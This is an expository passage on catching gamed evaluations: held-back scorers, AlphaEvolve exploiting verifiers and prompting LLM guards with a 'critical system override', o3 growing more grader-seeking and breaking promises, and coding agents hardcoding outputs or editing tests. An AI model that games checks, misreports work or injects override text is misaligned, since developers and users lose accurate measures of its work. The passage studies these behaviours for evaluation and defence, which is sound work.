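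Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their gold model has 70 billion weights, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest data set has 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

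M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Once K exceeds about ln M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks fitting the proxy's errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the experiments. This strengthens the case for deciding how far to optimise from the amount of feedback available, but the "gold" scores still come from a model, not from people.

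### Exploited verifiers in mathematics

Such exploits occur even in mathematics, where a program can often check an answer exactly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model rewrite programs and keeps those that do best under a scorer supplied by the user. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. The mathematicians also reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring code instead of genuine solutions.

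Some loopholes arise because a computer can't check a condition everywhere. If a function must never be negative, the verifier may test it only at a fixed list of points, and the search can find a function that dips below zero between them. Testing at new points may reveal the dips, so held-out cases help here. Other loopholes come from rounding errors or tolerances, and these apply to new points as well. The table lists some loopholes that the researchers blocked, either after seeing an exploit or as a precaution.

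| Task | Loophole | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Find a polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance | Move points very close together or very far apart | Compare distances by their ratios |
| Make seven equal, infinitely long cylinders all touch one another | Use nearly parallel cylinders, for which rounding errors are large | Require every contact to lie inside a fixed cube |
| Place points so that no set of them forms a convex polygon of a given size | Use points that almost coincide or almost lie on a line | Reject such arrangements |

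Another safeguard is a scorer that can underestimate a result but never overestimate it. One task was to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Georgiev and colleagues divided the solid into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, and they estimate the true volume at 1.84.

Language models used as part of a scorer were easier to exploit. In one game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions to prevent overfitting. The best programs nevertheless worded their questions so that the model revealed the function, which works for any function. Restricting the model's answers to "yes" and "no" stopped this.

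In a logic puzzle about three guards, one of whom always lies, AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that should win the full $110 every time. The strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't follow its complicated question. After many more attempts, AlphaEvolve reached $110 with a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The scorer therefore ranked an exploit above a correct solution. If the guards had been ordinary code that followed the puzzle's rules exactly, the correct solution would have scored $110 and the exploit would have scored less.

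Researchers can also reserve a stricter calculation for checking the final result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. A separate program then converted the result to exact fractions and redid the calculation, replacing each logarithm with a conservative bound. AlphaEvolve optimised only the rounded calculation, so the exact one served as a held-back scorer. This check can establish that a construction meets the stated conditions, but not that they are the right conditions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

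### Telling whether a model serves its grader

Suppose one model does what its users want, while another does whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both models produce the same outputs, and no second scorer can tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second kind of model reward-seeking and detect it by changing what the model believes about the grader.

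The experiment, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, goes as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour with two harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks in code.
2. Generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double. Fine-tune one copy of the model on them.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
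4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks, and record how often each uses single quotes.

If the first copy uses single quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the users. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models respond, so the model has no described behaviour to imitate. The parties' preferences must conflict because, in earlier trials with documents about a single party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, and the test couldn't identify whose wishes they followed. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, partly because a model might recognise that as a test.

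To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in most comparisons. It failed for the user-pleasing version on three of four sets of tasks, where the gap slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly. For a stronger check, they used models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version, and it rose from 2 to 15 points for another model, Kimi K2.5.

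They then tested four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while gaps between the other parties changed little. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

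| Stage of o3 training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was already dishonest before reading any documents, breaking the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty removed most of this dishonesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A test of willingness to falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

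The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. A small gap is hard to interpret because a model may fail to recall the documents while it works.

### When the second scorer is also a proxy

The second scorer is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model differs from what people want. Even exact arithmetic can fail if its input is wrong. *NeuralCert* (2026), a system for certifying mathematical constructions, treats any disagreement between its rounded and exact calculations as a sign of error. In one early version, the rounded calculation output noise as a result, and the exact calculation certified it.

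The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes an experiment in which a researcher named Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump. Krcah first scored the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The new winners were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air. Their scores were almost ten times higher, and Krcah found the trick only by watching them.

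The second measure failed because evolution was now selecting for high scores on it. If Krcah had held it back, it would have exposed the towers at once, since their lowest block never left the ground. A held-back scorer can be imperfect, as long as its flaws differ from those of the first and the search has had no chance to find them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 high-scoring programs are exploits, and that a second scorer rejects 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 genuine solutions. Of the 875 programs that pass both scorers, 20 are exploits, so the share of exploits falls from 10% to 2.3%. If both scorers had the same flaw, the second might reject none of the exploits. For example, two reward models trained on the same people's choices may both favour long answers. Agreement between scorers is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement, which shows that at least one is wrong. If the developer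 starts selecting programs by both scorers, the 2.3% figure no longer holds, because the search will then favour exploits that pass both.

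## Hidden test suites for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, usually checking its work against a set of visible tests, which also score it. A developer who wants an independent measure can write a second suite and keep it hidden until the agent has finished, as the program-repair studies did on a small scale. When a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, either the program or a hidden test is wrong. A hidden suite alone can't show whether the agent gamed the visible tests.

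### Two suites from one specification

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrote paired suites for 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. A developer can build such a pair as follows:

1. Write a specification that covers each feature and how the features work together.
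2. Write a reference program that meets it.
3. Write visible tests that each check one feature.
4. Write hidden tests that each combine several of those features, without adding any requirement.
5. Run the reference program on both suites, and correct any test that it fails.
6. Give the agent the specification, some starter code and the visible tests. Withhold the hidden tests and their results.
7. Run both suites on the finished program, and compute

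gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test combines all three in one query.

The average task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests, but some suites are much smaller. The SQL database task has only 11 hidden tests, so a single failure changes the gap by 9 points. The hidden tests are also harder by design, unlike those in a random split, so part of any drop may reflect the added difficulty, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test.

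### Near-perfect visible scores

Zhao and colleagues ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they paired with several models. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the search procedure that chose which version of the program to improve next. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap.

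The gap grew with the size of the task, measured in lines of code in the reference program. The researchers fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds. The line rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in size (the paper's abstract gives 28), or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

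One of the largest gaps came from obvious gaming. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. It had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the same run, but the search procedure ranked candidates by their scores on the visible tests, so it selected the table.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap in points |
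|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler: table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| C compiler: earlier version from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database: features built separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, developed on a standard suite | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

### Honest programs have gaps too

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements, so a program that meets the specification passes both suites, and a gap must come from gaming. A program with a gap does fail to meet the specification, but ordinary mistakes can also cause that failure, so a gap doesn't prove gaming.

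A large gap can arise without any gaming. Suppose a programmer gets every feature right on its own, and any two features work together with a probability of 90%, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test that combines three features involves three pairs, so the program passes it with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. With four features there are six pairs, and the probability is 53%. The gap is then 27 or 47 points. For a better programmer, whose feature pairs work together 98% of the time, it is 6 or 11 points.

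This simple model predicts both of SpecBench's main trends. Larger programs have more features that must work together, and weaker models make more mistakes in combining them. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, as ranked by MMLU benchmark scores. Gaming could produce the same trend if weaker models resort to it more often, so the trend fits both explanations.

Other evidence in the paper favours honest failure as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand and rarely found deliberate exploits. The most common problem was the one in the database example, where features worked separately but did not share information, and they write that this is not deliberate. When they added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but it rose by 25 on the C compiler and hardly moved on several tasks. This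 suggests that the agents couldn't build the combinations even when they could test them.

Claude's C Compiler is an even clearer case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision and tested it on a standard suite of over 900 C programs. SpecBench's visible tests played no part in the compiler's development, so it can't have gamed them, yet it has a gap of 14.5 points. It failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests, mostly because it accepts invalid programs it should reject. The standard suite, which also supplied 150 of the hidden tests, contains only valid programs, so it had never exposed this weakness.

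Part of the disagreement is about what "reward hacking" means. Zhao and colleagues use the term for any case in which the visible score rises above true compliance, whatever the agent was doing. Under that definition, the gap does measure reward hacking. It shows how far a visible score overstates the quality of a program, which is what someone deciding whether to use the program needs to know. But as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, the gap records differences in test outcomes, not hardcoding or tampering.

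Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Inferring reward hacking would be safe in their own environment, because its original check is complete. A model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. A wrong answer can therefore pass only if the model has changed one of the files. Tests of a large program are never complete in this way, so a faulty program can pass them even if the model didn't try to cheat.

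For ordinary coding problems, Khalifa and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5-nano, look for signs of cheating in solutions that passed the visible tests. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.60 to 0.81. They trained one 7-billion-parameter coding model in the number game, first on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then by reinforcement learning. Among the model's solutions to ordinary coding problems that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as cheating rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it.

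The research group EleutherAI ran into the same difficulty while building a set of about 750 coding problems with deliberately exploitable checkers. It measured hacking as the difference between the scores from the exploitable checker and a secure one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a training run in which many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the exploitable checker tested too little. Later versions of the data set produced fewer of these.

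The size of the gap between visible and hidden test scores is more informative than its existence. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that works on the public test data but not on hidden data. About 70% of the runs judged honest scored at least slightly worse on the hidden data. For tasks scored by accuracy, their median gap was 0.5 points, compared with 25 points for the runs judged to have cheated. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Gaps in honest runs can be much larger on coding tasks. In *hacktrace* (2026), eight training runs classed as honest had gaps of 8 to 25 points between the share of solutions that passed the visible tests and the share that passed all tests.

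### Comparing hidden tests with other detectors

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared several ways of detecting gaming on the same programs. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. An agent works in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the tests and the script that runs them, all of which it can edit. The researchers secretly held back a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. They also checked for edits to the test files and had language-model judges read the final code. People then reviewed the cases any method had flagged.

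The three agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nine of the problems the tests were unfair, for example because they accepted only one of several valid answers. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test:

| What the reviewers found | 145 ordinary problems | 9 problems with unfair tests |
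|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 2 | 5 |
| Partial method that suited the visible tests | 3 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, too slow or missing an edge case | 4 | 0 |

On ordinary problems, only two of the nine failures came from gaming. The honest attempts among them each failed just one hidden test. Hidden tests also missed some gaming, since four solutions classed as gamed passed both suites. In one, Gemini had edited the test script even though its solution was correct. Three of Claude's partial methods also passed both suites.

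The judges did better. Gabor and colleagues checked them on 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, including 12 confirmed cases of gaming.

| Judge | False alarms, ordinary problems | Missed, ordinary problems | False alarms, unfair tests | Missed, unfair tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

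Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 cases (16.7%) and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other solutions. The researchers concluded that hidden tests added very little to a judge, and left them out when they compared further models. Some of Claude's gamed programs failed even the visible tests. A judge can still recognise the stored answers in such a program, but hidden tests can't distinguish it from a genuine attempt that failed.

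The check for edited files was less useful here. It flagged about six of Gemini's runs, but in nearly all of them the agent had deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

These error rates are probably too low. The reviewers examined only 27 cases, nearly all of them flagged by some detector, so the figures would not include gaming that every method missed. Contest problems also have short solutions, which are easy for a judge to read. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with results on longer tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's judge also missed 16.7% of cases, but its false alarm rate was 4.6%.

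### Tasks that an honest program can't pass

Another approach is to make gaming the only way to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified to contradict the written task. They either changed a single expected answer or added a test that conflicts with an existing one, so that no consistent program can pass both. They told the agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if the two conflicted. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also removed any altered test that the official fix or the unchanged code could pass.

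GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one changed answer and 54% of those whose tests conflicted, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects on how often agents cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests when the prompt told it to pass all tests, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report any flaw. Giving GPT-5 a way to hand the task back to a person cut its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they lost useful feedback.

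Claude models acting as judges caught 86 to 89% of the known cases of cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench, where the programs are larger and an agent can offer a plausible excuse. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 defended the wrong behaviour as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the excuse.

A pass on such a task means that the agent broke an instruction, but the result isn't always bad. Gabor and colleagues object that in many of the recorded cheats, the agent corrected a test that was wrong, which a user might welcome. The rates also measure what agents do when honest success is impossible, not what share of ordinary passes are gamed. On EvilGenie's ordinary problems, reviewers found gaming in fewer than 1% of Codex's runs with GPT-5.

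In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant opportunities to cheat in text games, rather than coding problems, and automatically record whether an agent takes them. The agent gets a set of files that may include the answer, the opponent's instructions or a bug in the game's code. Averaged over four kinds of opportunity, the share of trials with a recorded hack ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. For most of the models tested for an effect of difficulty, this share rose as the game got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced the share but did not eliminate it.

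This method needs no judge, but it detects only hacks that use the planted opportunities. It may also count some innocent behaviour, because it records opening the answer file as a hack even if the agent was only looking around.

### What a failed hidden test implies

The probability that a solution failing the hidden tests was gamed depends on how common gaming is. Suppose 1,000 solutions pass the visible tests and 50 of them (5%) are gamed. If 84% of the gamed solutions and 10% of the other 950 fail the hidden tests, there are 42 failures from gamed solutions and 95 from the rest. Only 42 of the 137 failures, or about 31%, are then due to gamed solutions.

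Now suppose a judge also reads the code, with the error rates that METR found: it misses 16.7% of gamed solutions and wrongly flags 4.6% of honest ones. If its errors are independent of the test results, the numbers are as follows:

| Group | Gamed | Honest | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 solutions | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Fail the hidden tests | 42 | 95 | 31% |
| Flagged by the judge | 42 | 44 | 49% |
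| Fail the hidden tests and flagged by the judge | 35 | 4 | 89% |
| Pass the hidden tests | 8 | 855 | 0.9% |

The same result follows from multiplying odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of gaming by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

odds of gaming = (5/95) × (84/10) × (83.3/4.6) ≈ 8 to 1

The multiplication is valid only if the hidden tests and the judge err independently. They may not, because an honest but clumsy program is more likely both to fail a hidden test and to look suspicious to a judge. A judge who knows that a program failed the hidden tests may also be quicker to suspect it. If the judge wrongly flagged honest programs that failed the hidden tests four times as often, at 18.4%, the share of gamed programs among those flagged by both methods would fall from 89% to 67%.

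The most useful evidence to add to a hidden test score comes from something other than tests or someone's impression of the code. In *Building to the Test*, for example, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests and learn which ones failed, but couldn't see the tests' code. They passed 221 or 222 tests in 11 of these runs, and in the other the agent never ran the tests. However, in seven of the 12, at least some of the tested behaviour was in a demonstration page instead of the library.

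To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the library and ran the tests again. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed without the library's resizing code, which showed that the code did nothing. In a run where the page did use the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29. The experiment also shows why developers should withhold the results of hidden tests as well as their code. Ma and colleagues don't call the agents' behaviour reward hacking, because the tests were genuine, but the agents had optimised for them and neglected the rest of the request.

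Records of an agent's actions are another source of evidence, although suspicious behaviour doesn't always help the agent. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed training runs on software-repair tasks. About 30% showed signs of fitting the visible tests, but these runs succeeded less often than average (52% compared with 60%). Runs where the agent retrieved material containing the solution succeeded 72% of the time.

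### When the hidden tests are wrong

Hidden tests can themselves be faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because models are more likely to fail tasks with faulty tests, but these 82 tasks alone make up 16% of it.

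OpenAI describes two main kinds of flaw:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5% of the audited tasks) insist on details of one particular solution. In one task, the tests import a helper function by a name that the description never mentions. A correct fix without a function of that name fails before the tests have checked what it does.
- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for behaviour that the description doesn't request. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

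Both kinds of test reject correct solutions, and an agent that passes them may have done so by recalling the official fix. Running the reference program can't reveal either flaw, because the tests were written to fit that program. Finding the flaws requires a second correct solution with a different design, or a reviewer who compares each test with the task description.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In one, the description specifies one leading space on a line, but the hidden tests require two. Engineers also judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient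 tests were the most common fault.

Lenient tests affect SWE-bench Verified too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a language model to write additional tests and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, and the leading agent dropped to fifth place. Some of these rejections may be mistaken, since stricter tests can be too narrow.

Failing a hidden test is much weaker evidence of gaming when the tests are faulty. In the example, if faulty tests raise the share of honest solutions that fail from 10% to 30%, the number of honest failures rises from 95 to 285, and only 13% of all failures come from gamed solutions.

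### Deciding about a solution that fails

An evaluator can deal with a solution that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones in this order:

1. **Repeat the failure.** Run the solution again in a clean environment with the original test files. Some tests fail because of the operating system or the software version.
2. **Check the test.** Ask whether the specification requires what the test checks, and whether a correct solution with a different design would pass. If not, repair or remove the test and rescore every model, not just this one.
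3. **Count the solution as wrong if the test is fair.** This holds whether the cause was gaming or a mistake, so the score doesn't have to wait for the remaining steps.
4. **Look at the pattern of failures.** One missed edge case suggests an honest error. Near-total failure after a near-perfect visible score suggests stored answers, but it can also mean that the features don't work together.
5. **Rewrite some visible tests with new values.** Keep the feature and the difficulty the same. An honest program should still pass most of them, while a program with stored answers will fail. This separates stored answers from trouble with combined features, which the original hidden tests can't do.
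6. **Look for direct evidence.** Read the code for branches that serve only to recognise a test. Search the agent's log for changes to the tests or the scoring, and for attempts to find the official fix online or in the version history. Have a judge or a person read the code without knowing the hidden result.
7. **Classify the cause.** Call it gaming only if there is direct evidence. Otherwise record an honest error, a partial method or an unknown cause.

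For step 7, the review rules in *FrogNano* (2026) usefully distinguish whether an exploit was present from whether it could have changed the score. An agent that weakens a test has attempted to game the evaluation, even if the evaluator restores the original file before scoring.

The evaluator should also put a sample of the solutions that pass both suites through steps 5 to 7. In the example, eight of the 50 gamed solutions passed both. An agent can also get an undeserved pass without gaming the tests. In a case from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. The checker wrongly accepted the work, but there was no sign that the agent had tried to exploit the checker.

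## Searching for the cases a model fails

In one evolution experiment, neural networks passed a test of learning while ignoring nearly everything in it. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, studied why networks that learn a new skill tend to lose old ones. They presented simulated agents with a series of objects, rewarding them for eating edible ones and punishing them for eating poisonous ones. They randomly changed which objects were poisonous in each generation, so that agents had to learn which to eat rather than inherit the answers.

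Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment that evolved high-scoring networks with almost no connections, which ignored most of their inputs. The researchers had always presented edible and poisonous items in turn, so a network could score well by alternating between eating and refusing. Shuffling the order exposed this strategy, because a network that alternates is then right only about half the time. Testing the networks on new objects in the same alternating order would not have exposed it.

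### Why a random split misses shortcuts

The order of the items was a shortcut throughout the collection. A random split leaves such a pattern in both the training and held-out data, as with the ascending order in the median examples, so a model that relies on it shows almost no generalisation gap.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the location instead of the shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

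Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller. Varying the sizes would expose a network that counts pixels, but not one that uses location. Each changed test exposes only the shortcuts it breaks, so testers need some idea of which shortcuts the model might be using. These can be hard to guess. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals, for example by a metal token visible on the X-ray, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was at each one.

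### Adding a distraction

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that models found answers by looking for words that also appear in the question. The models had to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by picking out a phrase. The test adds a sentence that resembles the question without answering it:

1. Take a question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", and change its key words. Here ABC becomes NBC, and domestic becomes foreign.
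2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.
5. Add the sentence to the end of the paragraph, and ask the original question.

Step 4 produced up to five versions of each sentence. The main test used the version that misled the model most, and an easier test used a version chosen at random. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

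| | Original paragraph | One random version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The results for people show that the questions were still answerable. Most of the drop in human scores in the last column comes from taking the worst of several attempts, since anyone makes an occasional slip. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed questions they had previously answered correctly, 96.6% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence.

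Retraining one model on such sentences raised its score on the main test from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, barely above the 34.3 it scored without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. A developer who trains on a failure should therefore hold back a different version of it to test the repair.

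Distractions still affect much newer models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant material to 11 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The text resembling the question lowered the score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the AIME mathematics exam.

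Irrelevant material doesn't always make a model less accurate. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to short logic puzzles, and most of the open models it tested remained stable with 32 of them. Several still solved every puzzle with 128 added rules, although a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Models that reason at length are not reliably better at ignoring distractions. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that such models generally mentioned irrelevant details in an image more often than the models they were built from. Both kinds did so more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

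### Cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

Testers who suspect a particular shortcut can write cases where it must fail. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) does this for models that judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

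MNLI, a standard training set for this task, has about 393,000 pairs, of which 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. The rule is therefore right on 89% of the pairs it applies to. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, a drop that would hardly show on a random test set.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs, called HANS, from templates. Half support this rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and half contradict it. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best at the time. All four scored well on MNLI's own test set and were almost always right on the HANS pairs that support the rule. On the pairs that contradict it, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

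A single average can hide this pattern. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the test with BERT models trained in the usual way. They got nearly everything right in one half of the test but only 1 to 10% right in each of the three parts of the other half. Their overall score was 52%, about what guessing would give.

Researchers now test newer and larger models than BERT for similar shortcuts by removing information that people would need to answer. For example, they delete all the nouns from an item or shuffle its words. A model that still answers correctly may be using a shortcut, or it may have memorised the item. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) separates these explanations by using unseen items, which the models can't have memorised. It reports the same shortcut pattern in all eight large language models it tested.

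### Changing an item so that its answer flips

HANS tests one suspected rule. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require naming the shortcut in advance in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). An expert changes a test item slightly so that the right answer changes. One item asks whether a sentence about two chow dogs describes a picture correctly. Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false but leaves nearly everything else the same, including most features that a shortcut could use.

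An item and its altered versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, which took roughly one person-week per thousand items. Accuracy was lower on the altered items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Consistency was lower still, partly because it requires several correct answers at once. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each item right would be consistent on only 41% of sets of four.

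Contrast tests can also change the ranking of recent models. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model could also answer "drive" because it always prefers the cautious option. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a hidden requirement applies in one version and disappears in the other after a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. If p is the share of correct answers when the requirement applies, and q is the share of cases in which the model acts as if it applied when it doesn't, then

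paired score = ½[p + (1 − q)]

A model that always takes the cautious option has p = 1 and q = 1, so its paired score is 50%.

| | Requirement applies: correct (p) | Requirement absent: acts as if it applied (q) | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 71% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93% |

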